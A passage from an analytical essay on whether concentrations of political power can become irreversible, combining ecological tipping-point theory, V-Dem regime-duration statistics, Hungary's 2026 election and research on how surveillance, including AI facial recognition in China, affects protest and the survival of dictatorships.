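The best-known collapse is that of the cod off Newfoundland in the early 1990s. Harper, Carrier-Belleau and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaps in tipping points research across freshwater, marine, and terrestrial ecosystems* that it displaced around 35,000 fishers and fish-plant workers and cut yearly revenue from cod landings by more than $200 million. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and kept the moratorium until 2024, when it allowed a small catch. That was most of a working life for people in towns that depended on cod, but a condition that begins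 to lift after three decades is far from permanent.

These are single cases, and the share of all such shifts that reverse is much harder to establish. The largest collection of them is an online database run by the Stockholm Resilience Centre. *The Regime Shifts Database* (Biggs, Peterson and Rocha, 2018) introduced it with 28 types of shift and more than 300 cases, and by 2025 it held over 30 types and 3,500 cases. A count of reversals in it would still be a poor guide to the overall rate because, according to Rocha and colleagues, research mostly reports places where a shift occurred and seldom those where one might have occurred but didn't. Harper and colleagues write that reversibility after a tipping point remains uncertain in many systems.

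In this field, "irreversible" also means less than it might seem to. On the coding form of the Regime Shifts Database (2013), it means irreversible on a time scale of 100 years, and the other choices are "hysteretic", "readily reversible" and "unknown". The entry on tundra turning into northern forest is marked both "irreversible" and "unknown". Even a dictatorship with a 1% exit rate may well last a century, so a political condition could count as irreversible by this standard and still be far from near-absorbing. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these terms and found that about three-quarters did not define them.

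Some ecologists doubt that the two-valley picture fits most ecosystems. In *Reconciling global tipping point theories*, Dearing, Thompson and colleagues (2025) would restrict it to simple, well-mixed systems such as small lakes. They cite studies in which even lakes responded to nutrients in a roughly straight line and recovered the same way. Rocha and colleagues accept that many lakes do not behave as the theory predicts, but suggest that researchers may lack the right data to test it. Researchers usually know the concentration of nutrients in the water, whereas the theory concerns the amount flowing in.

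Dearing and colleagues support their view with an analogy to magnets. A magnet made of a single domain, a region in which all the magnetism points one way, resists an opposing field until it flips all at once, and it is equally hard to flip back. In a magnet with many domains, the domains flip, and can return, one at a time. They argue that patchy landscapes are like magnets with many domains. A world of many countries is perhaps similar, because one country may lose its freedom and regain it while its neighbours stay as they are. A world under one uniform system of control would be more like the single-domain magnet. It would withstand small disturbances, but if it failed, it might fail everywhere at once.

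### Losses that nothing can restore

Buhr and colleagues distinguish two senses of "irreversible". A change is irreversible in the relative sense if it will not reverse within a period people care about, and in the categorical sense if it can never reverse, as when a species dies out. Both senses can apply to the same event. Some climate scientists think that Arctic summer sea ice would return if the climate cooled, with no hysteresis. Rocha and colleagues reply that the species that depend on the ice may be extinct by then, and that the cultures built around it may be gone for longer than human generations.

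Short of extinction, recovery depends on what survives to repopulate the damaged area. Holling observed that most disturbed systems that recovered fully were open ones, which plants and animals could reinvade from elsewhere. In a laboratory experiment he described, the numbers of predatory mites and the mites they ate swung more and more wildly when both could move freely through the enclosure. Barriers that slowed their movement allowed both to persist, which Holling took to show that a population that dies out in one place can return from another. But damage can spread to the places that would supply the newcomers. As algae take over more coral reefs in a region, fewer young corals are available to resettle any of them, so reefs that could each have recovered if only one had been damaged may all stay damaged.

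The political equivalents would include people who have run an independent court or newspaper, exiles who can return, and free countries nearby. Bostrom points out that a bad world government would have no neighbours, which in ecological terms rules out reinvasion. If every country lost its freedom at once, none could help the others recover.

People cannot rebuild a lost species from a description, however, but they can write down the rules of an election, and a country can hold one after generations without any. Even if every copy of the rules disappeared, people invented elections once and could do so again. Most political losses therefore look irreversible only in the relative sense. Killings are the clearest exception, since no later government can undo the extermination of a people. But knowing how to hold an election is of little use to citizens who cannot force one. If ordinary people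 lost their economic and military leverage, they might remember democracy for a very long time without being able to restore it.

### How far the analogy holds

The most obvious difference between a lake and a country is that people anticipate and plan. A ruler who benefits from concentrated power can work to keep the outside pressure favourable, and so gain partial control over a, which the model treats as given. This would make hysteresis worse than in an ecosystem. Planning also helps the ruler's opponents, because they can save their strength for a good moment. Hastings and colleagues note that in systems with cycles, the same push may tip the system at one point in the cycle and have no effect at another. A succession crisis is an obvious candidate for such a moment. Research on ecological tipping has mostly given human choice a minor role, as Rocha and colleagues acknowledge.

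More basically, researchers have no agreed measure of x. Different kinds of power can move in opposite directions, as when a government loses its hold on the economy but tightens its hold on the army. With several dimensions, the tipping point becomes a boundary made up of many combinations of conditions. Rocha and colleagues add that a jump in a one-dimensional model can become a smooth change when the process is spread across space. The number 0.385 therefore can't be applied to any actual country, and nobody can measure s for China or the United States and calculate a half-life from it. The shape of the relationship might still carry over. Where governments fall mainly because of ordinary shocks, modest damping of those shocks could make them last enormously longer.

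Resilience in Holling's sense is not necessarily good, although ecologists usually want to protect the forest or the lake they study. A pond choked with weeds is resilient, and a dictatorship can be too. The cubic model is symmetrical, and nothing in the equation marks x = 1 as the better state. Rocha and colleagues similarly object that the fashionable phrase "positive tipping points" leaves open for whom the outcome is positive. Advice to make society more resilient is therefore incomplete, and it could be harmful in a country where power is already concentrated, because people there would want to make the present order easier to overturn.

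A defender of the theory can accept all of this, because its main use in politics is to separate questions that are easy to confuse. Holling wrote that his approach does not require precise predictions of the future, only a qualitative ability to design systems that can absorb the unexpected. Suppose someone calls a dictatorship permanent because it has put down every protest for forty years. That record shows that the government recovers quickly from small disturbances, but not how large a shock it could survive, whether its methods are wearing down its own defences, or whether anyone could still build an alternative if it fell.

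## How long political regimes last and how often they recover

The historical record can provide rough exit rates for real countries, which a model with two basins can't. V-Dem's experts have scored the political institutions of most countries for every year since 1900. Researchers have used these scores to measure how long institutions stay unchanged and how often countries that lose democracy regain it.

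### How long institutions stay the same

*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) plots each country as a point moving across a map. The map's two coordinates come from V-Dem's measures for 1900 to 2021, reduced by principal component analysis, which combines many overlapping measures into a few that keep most of the variation. One coordinate runs from autocracy to democracy, and the other captures a trade-off between electoral capabilities and civil liberties. Switzerland has stayed in the democratic part of the map throughout. Japan began the century in the middle as a monarchy, shifted towards autocracy in the 1940s and moved rapidly to democracy after the Second World War. Hungary has moved across much of the map.

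Most countries' political regimes change little from one year to the next. Large changes, such as Germany's in 1933 or Chile's in the coup of 1973, are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Their frequency follows a power law, in which the probability of a change of size s is proportional to s^(−μ), with estimates of μ between 1.6 and 2.4. If μ is 2 or below and nothing caps the size of changes, the average change is infinite. In practice, this means that a few huge changes account for most of the total. These data measure political outcomes rather than the shocks that caused them, but they give some reason to think that the shocks are heavy-tailed too. Damping helps a ruler much less against heavy-tailed shocks than the two-basin model suggests.

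The time a country spends in roughly the same configuration also follows a power law. Uhlig and colleagues give the probability density of a stay of τ years as

ψ(τ) = α τ₀^α τ^(−(1+α))

where τ₀ is one year, the shortest stay that yearly data can register. They estimate α at about 1. Adding up the density beyond t years gives the chance that a stay lasts longer than that, (τ₀/t)^α, which with α = 1 is simply 1/t. One configuration in ten therefore lasts more than 10 years and one in twenty lasts more than 20. It follows that a configuration that has lasted 10 years has an even chance of lasting 10 more, and one that has lasted 50 has an even chance of lasting another 50.

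The exit rate at age t is also 1/t, so it falls from 10% a year at age 10 to 2% at age 50 and 1% at age 100. The table compares this with a constant exit rate that gives the same 50% chance of exit over the next ten years.

| Age reached | Chance for a 10-year-old configuration if the exit rate falls as 1/t | Chance if the exit rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 50% |
| 50 years | 20% | 6% |
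| 100 years | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | practically zero |

The last row goes far beyond the 122 years of data. Even if the pattern held that long, it would not produce an absorbing state, because the yearly chances 1/t add up without limit and every configuration would eventually end. It also would not produce a near-absorbing state on any timescale that matters to people alive now, because a configuration's remaining half-life equals its age and would reach a thousand years only once the configuration was a thousand years old. AI would have to break this pattern to make a concentration of power irreversible within decades.

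An exit in these data can be a move toward autocracy. Kuwait, for example, left its old configuration in 2024 by becoming more autocratic when the emir suspended the National Assembly. A handover from one dictator to a similar one may not count as an exit. The exponent also covers democracies and autocracies together, so it is not an estimate of how long dictatorships last.

Uhlig and colleagues then asked whether waiting times and step sizes are enough to reproduce the way countries move. In their model, a country waits for a random time drawn from the distribution of waiting times, jumps by a random amount drawn from the distribution of step sizes, and repeats. They simulated 10,000 such paths of 31 years each and compared them with the 108 countries that have unbroken data for 1990 to 2020. For each path, they measured the distance between a country's positions at the start and end of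 a given time gap, squared it, and averaged the squares over the whole path. Real countries differ on this measure by a factor of nearly a hundred, and the model matched both their average and their spread.

The match is impressive for a model that leaves out wars, economic crises and elections. But the researchers estimated the model's two ingredients from the same data, so the match shows that those ingredients are enough to describe the movement but doesn't show that the model can forecast it. The model also has no absorbing state, meaning one that a regime can never leave, and 31 years of data would be too few to reveal one.

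### Zones of stability and the cases left out

To check whether waiting times differ across the map, Uhlig and colleagues drew a small circle around each country's position in each year and recorded how long the country took to leave it (the first-passage time). They then averaged these times by region of the map for successive 30-year windows.

Between 1900 and 1930, the most stable regimes were democracies and an intermediate group that included colonies such as South Africa and monarchies such as Hungary. The intermediate group disappeared by mid-century as empires and monarchies fell. A new stable group formed among the most autocratic regimes. Between 1960 and 1990, their first-passage times, which measure how long regimes go without major change, reached up to twice their earlier values, and Albania hardly changed at all. After 1990 this autocratic group became less stable, although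 it and the democracies were still the most stable groups. Only the democratic group remained stable in all four periods.

Extreme autocracy was a deep basin for a few decades and then became shallower, which seems encouraging because it suggests that its stability depended on the period. But if a country never left its circle before the records ended, Uhlig and colleagues treated its first-passage time as undefined and dropped it from the average. This choice matters little for most purposes, but here it excludes the cases most relevant to whether a concentration of power could be irreversible.

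Suppose that nine dictatorships end after 5 years each and a tenth is still in place when the data stop after 30. The average is 5 years if we leave out the tenth and 7.5 if we count it as 30, which is still too low because the tenth has not ended. An average that counts only regimes that have ended would leave out all the time a country spent in an absorbing state, meaning one it could never leave.

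Leaving out unfinished stays may also explain part of the weakening since 1990. Because the data end in 2021, a stay that began in 2015 counts only if it ended within about six years, which lowers the recent averages. The averages for the democratic zone also fell in the last window, as we would expect if the method were partly responsible. Survival analysis, the statistical study of waiting times, avoids this problem by including unfinished stays and treating each as having lasted at least as long as observed so far.

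### Falling exit rates without entrenchment

The average exit rate can fall as regimes age even if none of them becomes more secure, because the weak ones end first. A falling rate therefore doesn't by itself show that rulers entrench themselves, though some surely do.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new regimes, 50 are fragile and fail at a rate of 20% a year, and the other 50 are sturdy and fail at 2% a year. These rates never change.

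| Years since the start | Regimes still standing | Fragile share of survivors | Average exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 62 | 27% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 46 | 12% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 34 | 2% | 2.3% |

The average exit rate falls from 11% to about 4% in ten years, even though each surviving regime's own exit rate is the same as on its first day.

A wider mixture can also reproduce the power law. If each regime has its own constant exit rate h, and these rates are spread across regimes with density b·e^(−bh), then low rates are common and high ones rare. The share of regimes that survive t years is the average of e^(−ht) over this spread, which is b/(b + t). For large t this share shrinks as 1/t, matching the exponent of 1 that Uhlig and colleagues found. With b = 10, the average exit rate is 10% a year at the start, and 9% of regimes last a century even though no regime's exit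 rate ever falls. We therefore can't tell from pooled durations whether regimes become safer as they age or the long-lived ones were safer from the start.

Sorting of this kind is not entirely reassuring, since it implies that some regimes had very low exit rates from the start. The two explanations differ on the value of acting early. If rulers entrench themselves over time, resistance in the second year is far more effective than in the twelfth, whereas if sorting explains everything, a given regime is equally easy to remove in any year.

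Some types of autocracy last longer than others. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), classify autocracies by whether a party, the military, a royal family or one person controls policy and appointments. Military governments tend to be the shortest-lived and ruling-party governments among the longest, with personal dictatorships in between. In any sample that mixes these types, the share of surviving regimes that end each year will fall as the military governments drop out. About half of the regime changes in their data replaced one autocracy with another, so people can live without democracy for much longer than a particular dictatorship lasts.

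The longest-lived cases look like the best historical candidates for permanence. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, and ended within a few years of its first serious reforms. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. Under the 3/n rule from medical trials, 78 years without the regime ending puts an upper limit of about 3.8% on its yearly chance of ending. This barely rules out the 4% yearly chance in the earlier example of a dictatorship.

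Even this limit is too strict, because North Korea attracts attention for having lasted so long. Of 100 dictatorships with an annual exit rate of 4%, about four would last 78 years by luck. North Korea's control over movement and information, among other things, is a better reason than its age to think the regime is unusually secure, and surveillance may itself help regimes last.

### How often democracies come back

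A more direct way to measure reversibility is to count how many democracies broke down and how many of those recovered. Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg did this for 1900 to 2023 in *U-Turns* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief. They found 99 episodes of autocratization (a substantial decline in democracy) that began in democracies. Nearly two-thirds started in the last 30 years of the period.

About 80% of such declines in democracies ended in breakdown, meaning the country became an electoral or closed autocracy. Since 1994, 41 of the 49 episodes with known outcomes have ended this way. But over the same three decades, democracy returned in a U-turn after 54% of breakdowns. Most U-turns happened quickly, with the decline halted and reversed on average about five years after it began, or roughly one electoral cycle. Countries that made U-turns often had independent courts, well-run elections and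 a united opposition.

Some other published recovery rates look higher because they measure something different. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examines only episodes in which a decline in democracy had already turned around. Of the 44 that began in democracies, 39 involved a breakdown, and nearly all of those countries became democracies again. The sample excludes countries that stayed autocratic, so this result does not mean that nearly all broken democracies recover. North Korea can't appear in the sample either because, as the paper notes, a country already at the bottom of the democracy scale has almost no room to decline before recovering.

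*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines how long recoveries last in countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about four-fifths of these countries held their restored level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90% have failed to do so. The only two recent exceptions, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year. After a recovery, officials loyal to the old government often stay in their posts, repressive laws remain in force, and the new leaders come to like the powers they have inherited. Zambia, often cited as an example of recovery, restored electoral democracy in 2022 but slipped back into borderline autocracy in 2025, according to Nord and colleagues (2026).

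This is bad news for democracy, but it is not evidence of irreversible power. A country that alternates between five years of autocracy and five years of democracy spends half its time under autocracy, but neither regime is close to permanent. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that many U-turns reflect political volatility. They also worry that each authoritarian episode makes the next recovery less likely. That would be more relevant to permanence, because a country whose chance of recovery keeps shrinking might eventually get stuck. They present this as a risk and do not estimate its size.

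### The ten-year pattern

The most worrying result in the V-Dem brief is that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level of democracy if the episode of autocratization lasted more than a decade. The brief concludes that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years.

That conclusion is too strong, because Nord and colleagues count a recovery as a U-turn only if democratization begins within five years of the end of the decline. If a dictatorship consolidates, remains stable for twenty years and then gives way to democracy, V-Dem records a decline and a separate democratization. In Ghana, for example, Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup at the end of 1981 and ruled for over a decade before democratization began in 1992. Nord and colleagues exclude this case from their U-turns because the link to the earlier decline had become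 too weak.

The rule makes sense for studying how people resist a decline, but it can't show whether long-lived autocracies are permanent, and many were not. V-Dem's researchers identified 149 episodes of democratization in 110 undemocratic countries between 1970 and 2024. About 70% of autocracies that begin to democratize succeed. Hungary itself became a democracy around 1990 after four decades of communist rule.

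The clock also starts when democracy begins to decline, which may be years before it breaks down, so it does not measure time under autocracy. Even Bolivia, the one possible exception, had a long decline followed by a short autocracy. Its democracy declined under Evo Morales, who governed from 2006 to 2019, but V-Dem dates the breakdown only to the annulled election of 2019, and the country was an electoral democracy again by 2021.

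The pattern also does not prove that something changes in the tenth year. Countries with strong courts and a united opposition may stop a decline early, so the declines that last beyond a decade would be those in other countries. A mixed population of fragile and sturdy regimes would produce the same pattern. Time itself could also plausibly matter, as loyalists replace retiring judges, independent newspapers close, and more voters have known no other government. There are too few long declines to separate these effects with confidence, and a single new case can change the pattern considerably.

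### Hungary after 2026

Hungary is that case. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to write a new constitution. They narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, took over the election commission, redrew constituencies and added bonus votes that favoured the largest party. *Hungary After Orbán*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that Fidesz came to control about 80% of the country's media, directly or through allies.

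Hungary's decline began in 2010, though V-Dem dates the episode from 2009 because it records the last year before a decline as the start. By 2025 Hungary had lost 0.451 points on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. This was the largest drop among the countries then declining that had not recently democratized. V-Dem classed Hungary as a liberal democracy when Orbán took office and as an electoral autocracy from 2018. By the spring of 2026 the decline had lasted about 16 years, past the ten-year mark, but the country had been an autocracy for only about eight.

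Fidesz lost the Hungarian parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. Tisza, a centre-right party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of 199 seats, eight more than it needed to amend the constitution. Orbán conceded before midnight (Mother Jones, 2026). Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, stresses that the opposition won under an electoral system that Fidesz had designed to keep itself in power. The same rules that had magnified Orbán's victories gave Tisza 71% of the seats for a little over half the vote. Electoral rules that help a ruling party concentrate power can therefore also speed up the reversal, if an opponent manages to win under them.

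International observers found that the election Orbán lost was not held on a level playing field. According to CSIS, economic decline was perhaps the deciding factor, though an unusually gifted opposition leader and heavy campaigning in the countryside also helped. Review of Democracy's *From Worst Offender to New Source of Hope* (2026) points out that Orbán's system had looked firmly established, as had the liberal democracy before it, and ended just as abruptly. In 2022, when Orbán won his fourth election in a row, an observer could easily have thought his system was permanent.

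However, a recovery only begins when a regime loses office. Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026) gives the fullest chronology of what has happened since, though it is unsigned and should be treated with some caution. According to the article, parliament voted in June to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had investigated journalists and civic groups for supposed foreign influence. A constitutional amendment in July removed President Tamás Sulyok and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the term of the court's president, a long-time Orbán ally. The European Union has released €4.2 billion in frozen funds.

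Other parts of the programme are unfinished or carry risks. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing for democracy campaigners, reports that the government has promised to spend 12 to 18 months drafting a new constitution and then hold a referendum. It also raises the question of whether Tisza will reform the electoral rules that now benefit it. The July amendment capped service in parliament at 12 years, including past terms, which according to Global Rift hurts the opposition most. Magyar's government made these changes with a two-thirds majority, as Orbán did when he built his system, and could also use it to entrench itself.

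In Poland, a broad coalition defeated the governing Law and Justice party in 2023, after eight years of democratic decline that had stopped short of breakdown. But the new government lacked the votes to override presidential vetoes, and in 2025 Poland was still less democratic than it had been in 2015. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, judges the damage in Hungary to be deeper than in Poland, Brazil or the United States, after four election cycles in which Fidesz captured courts, media and public bodies. She warns that many officials who can block reform are still in place, despite the Tisza party's majority.

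Hungary has therefore not yet broken the ten-year pattern. It would have to regain roughly its 2009 level to count as a full recovery, and V-Dem's latest scores end in 2025. So far, Hungary has shown only that voters can remove a government after 16 years of deliberate entrenchment. This is limited evidence about harsher dictatorships such as North Korea, whose rulers face none of the constraints that Orbán did. He still held elections that his opponents could win, accepted the result within hours, and governed an EU member state, so the EU could withhold money from him and strike down his laws.

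## What surveillance has done for the survival of dictatorships

Orbán's opponents could hold rallies, run for office and observe the vote count. In harsher dictatorships, secret police try to stop an opposition from forming, and AI could do much of their surveillance at a fraction of the cost. If surveillance has helped past dictatorships stay in power, better surveillance might make dictatorships even less likely to fall.

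Surveillance could protect a ruler in several ways. People who expect the police to catch them may stay at home instead of protesting. Police who know who organises the protests can arrest those few people and leave everyone else alone. A ruler can also use reports on the public mood to learn what to fix before anger turns into unrest. But the fear that keeps people off the streets also keeps them from saying what they think, which makes those reports less accurate.

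### Whether watchful regimes last longer

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) is the most direct test for the digital age. It scores dictatorships on six practices: censoring social media, monitoring it, shutting it down, filtering the internet, shutting down the internet, and promoting social media that the state controls. Only monitoring is surveillance in the ordinary sense, but the six scores rise and fall together so closely that it would be hard to study them separately. The data contain 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, not counting those caused by foreign invasion. This is about 3.7% a year, close to the 4% in the earlier example.

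When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, a one-unit rise in the score (a little more than one standard deviation) was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. For a regime at average risk, that is the difference between a 3.7% and a 2.4% chance of collapse each year, or between a half-life of 19 years and one of 29. Ten more years matter a great deal to the people living under the regime, but they are far from making it permanent.

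Even this modest link is uncertain. It lost statistical significance under two other standard methods of estimation. And when Frantz and colleagues followed each regime over time to see whether it became safer after increasing digital repression, the effect was close to zero. Following regimes over time better rules out the possibility that some third factor makes regimes like North Korea's both secure and repressive. But it could easily miss a real effect of moderate size, because there were only 41 collapses and most regimes' scores probably change slowly.

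The direction of the remaining bias is also unclear. Rich, well-organised governments can afford more surveillance, so a simple comparison would overstate how much surveillance contributes to their security. But governments in trouble also buy surveillance, which would make it look less useful than it is. There is good evidence of this second pattern in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next. The link was stronger, at 0.35 to 0.38, for unrest that could be attributed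 to the weather, so the unrest probably caused the purchases.

Events since 2017 allow a rough update. Frantz and colleagues rank 89 regimes by their average level of digital repression from 2000 to 2017. One of the top twenty, Saddam Hussein's, was ended by a foreign invasion. Of the other 19, at least five had fallen by the end of 2024: Tunisia's (which ranked third) and Egypt's in 2011, Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024. The 19 regimes account for roughly 400 regime-years from 2001 to 2024, which gives an exit rate of about 1.3% a year and a half-life of about 55 years. This exit rate is a third of the average for dictatorships, but with only five events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.9%. The list also includes China and the Gulf oil monarchies, which have other reasons to be stable. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein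 2025) extends the measurement of digital repression to 2024, so a proper retest is now possible.

### Deterring protest

The evidence that surveillance reduces protest is better than the evidence that it prolongs regimes. In Frantz and colleagues' data, a dictatorship had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest in a given year, and a one-unit rise in digital repression lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points. This result, unlike the one for survival, held within regimes over time.

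Older surveillance methods also seem to have worked. Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, recorded whether each of 111 non-democratic countries had a secret police force in each year from 1962 to 2010, and combined eight collections of protest data into a single scale. Countries had less protest in the years when they had such a force. The difference, 0.27 points on the scale, is larger than the drop in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate became less precise when they compared only years under the same regime. The study does not measure whether the regimes lasted longer.

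Testing the effect of facial recognition is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used thunder, rain and other weather conditions, which affect how likely people are to gather. They used a statistical procedure to pick out the combinations that best predicted unrest in one place when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The same weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect, and neither did AI that other government offices had bought.

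One weakness of this result is that the purchases aren't random, even though the weather is. Another is that the main estimate is significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version. Protests that depend on the weather are also, almost by definition, those with less committed participants. Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings don't mean China's stability depends mainly on AI.

We also can't convert these results into an exit rate. As in the two-basin model, how much a regime gains from weaker shocks depends on how common very large shocks are, and the Chinese data include only unrest small enough for the government to survive.

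Protest is also only one way for a dictatorship to end. Frantz and colleagues report that protests toppled 23% of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, elections about as many, and coups 9%. If surveillance had prevented every collapse through protest and changed nothing else, the exit rate would have fallen from 3.7% to about 2.8% a year. If it had also prevented the electoral defeats, the rate would have been 2%, for a half-life of 35 years. Rulers can also use surveillance on officers and ministers to prevent coups, which used to be the greater danger and ended about a third of the 198 dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000.

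Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules, partly because they watch themselves and one another. They also argue that the effect fades as people get used to the monitoring and revise their estimate of the risk, which suggests that deterrence has limits.

The second, from communist Poland, raised the possibility that surveillance provokes protest. It used police records from Upper Silesia, an industrial region where 49 of 297 municipalities had at least one secret police officer at some time between 1945 and 1989. Each additional officer was associated with more strikes by the Solidarity trade union and less sabotage at work. Dissidents' memoirs suggested that people protested openly because surveillance made them angry and because they wanted to prove they were not informers. To test whether surveillance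 caused these differences, the study used the fact that officers could build networks more easily where the local priest had agreed to spy. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, later corrected an error in their analysis. The effect on protest in that test shrank from 0.154 to 0.038 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effect on sabotage grew stronger. They still have other evidence linking surveillance to protest, but the case that surveillance provokes protest is weaker than it first appeared.

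### Finding the organisers

A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to treat them all alike. Shooting or jailing people at random is costly and can cause an uprising. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that such a ruler therefore spends money on welfare and public services, which satisfy the mildly unhappy and leave the committed opponents without followers. Once surveillance can identify those opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper, and the ruler can spend less on everyone else.

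Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield, a national police project that began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a person on a blacklist of petitioners booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished this phase and about 280 had not. Afterwards, public security spending in counties with a finished system rose 3.6% to 11.6% more than elsewhere, depending on the method.

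The second phase added street cameras in three waves of pilot counties, in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Pilot counties then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than the others. The average county arrested only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. In counties with the first-phase system, spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly, and the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra money for security, so even people who never thought of protesting were worse off.

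Xu's measures are imperfect. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and human rights groups' lists of prisoners are certainly incomplete. By 2017 the gap in arrests between pilot counties and the rest had closed. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, and these explanations have opposite implications for how long surveillance keeps working. The study also can't measure regime survival, because every county belonged to the same regime, which never fell.

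Other evidence also suggests that surveillance aids repression more than it replaces it. Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased after dictatorships stepped up digital repression. Egypt's government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 people. Xu notes that Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela circulated software listing the millions of voters who had tried to recall him, and that those voters' earnings fell by 5%. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced the development of six AI systems in six countries, including China and Russia. It found that pooling administrative data for police use was among the features that made repression easier, under both democratic and autocratic governments. Its case studies explain how such systems work but do not measure their effect on a regime's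 survival.

This kind of surveillance might also create a weakness. If a ruler spends less on keeping moderates content because the police can deal with radicals, the moderates' discontent may grow even while there are few protests. Holling's managed fisheries lost their resilience in a similar way.

### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, came closer than almost any other force to watching a whole population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16.4 million, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 people. Frantz and colleagues cite a similar estimate of one for every 66. Informers reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses, and the surviving files fill more than 100 kilometres of shelves.

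The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. In June 1989 it told party leaders that there were about 160 opposition groups, with some 2,500 active members and a hard core of about 60 people. Two of its informers, Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, each later led one of the parties formed that autumn. The Stasi also reported growing anger about shortages and travel restrictions, even among party members, but the leadership did little about it. On 31 August the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether there was about to be another uprising like that of 17 June 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed. One of them assured him that there was not, ten weeks before the Berlin Wall opened.

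Most of the events in between were public. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left for the West. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from a few thousand people in late September to 70,000 on 9 October. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready to stop them, but leaders in Berlin gave no order to attack and the local commanders held back. The Soviet troops in the country stayed in their barracks. A list of 60 names, though very useful against a movement of 2,500 people, is nearly useless against a crowd of 70,000. Choulis and colleagues cite research finding that political imprisonment in East Germany spurred protest, so arrests may even have helped the movement.

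Surveillance may well have made the East German regime less likely to fall in ordinary years, then failed against a shock that struck the whole bloc at once. The regime lasted 40 years, and the communist governments of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania all lost their hold on power in the same year it did. Romania's secret police had 450,000 informers by 1989, according to Choulis and colleagues, or about one for every 50 people. Moscow would no longer rescue the rulers of any of these countries.

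Some of the damage done by Stasi surveillance outlasted East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) estimated its effects after reunification by comparing areas on either side of administrative borders where the number of spies had differed. Where spying had been denser, people trusted one another and public institutions less for years afterwards. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment, according to an earlier version of the paper. If surveillance was already doing similar harm before 1989, it weakened the economy that the regime depended on, but it also destroyed some of the trust that opponents needed to organise.

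### Hidden preferences and sudden collapse

In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution, and 76% said that it had taken them completely by surprise. The economist Timur Kuran cites these figures in *Now Out of Never* (1991), which explains why people living under a hated government could be so surprised. People hide what they think under a dictatorship, so each of them sees quiet streets and can't tell how many others would like to protest.

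In Kuran's account, a person joins a protest once enough others have, because a crowd offers safety and makes success more likely. The number needed differs from person to person. In a society of ten people, for example, one might protest alone, two might join once two others are out, and the remaining seven might need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests, nobody follows, and the government looks secure. If one of the two who need two others then gets slightly angrier and needs only one, that person joins the protest. Each new arrival then brings out the next until all ten are protesting, so a small change in one person's feelings is enough to cause a revolution.

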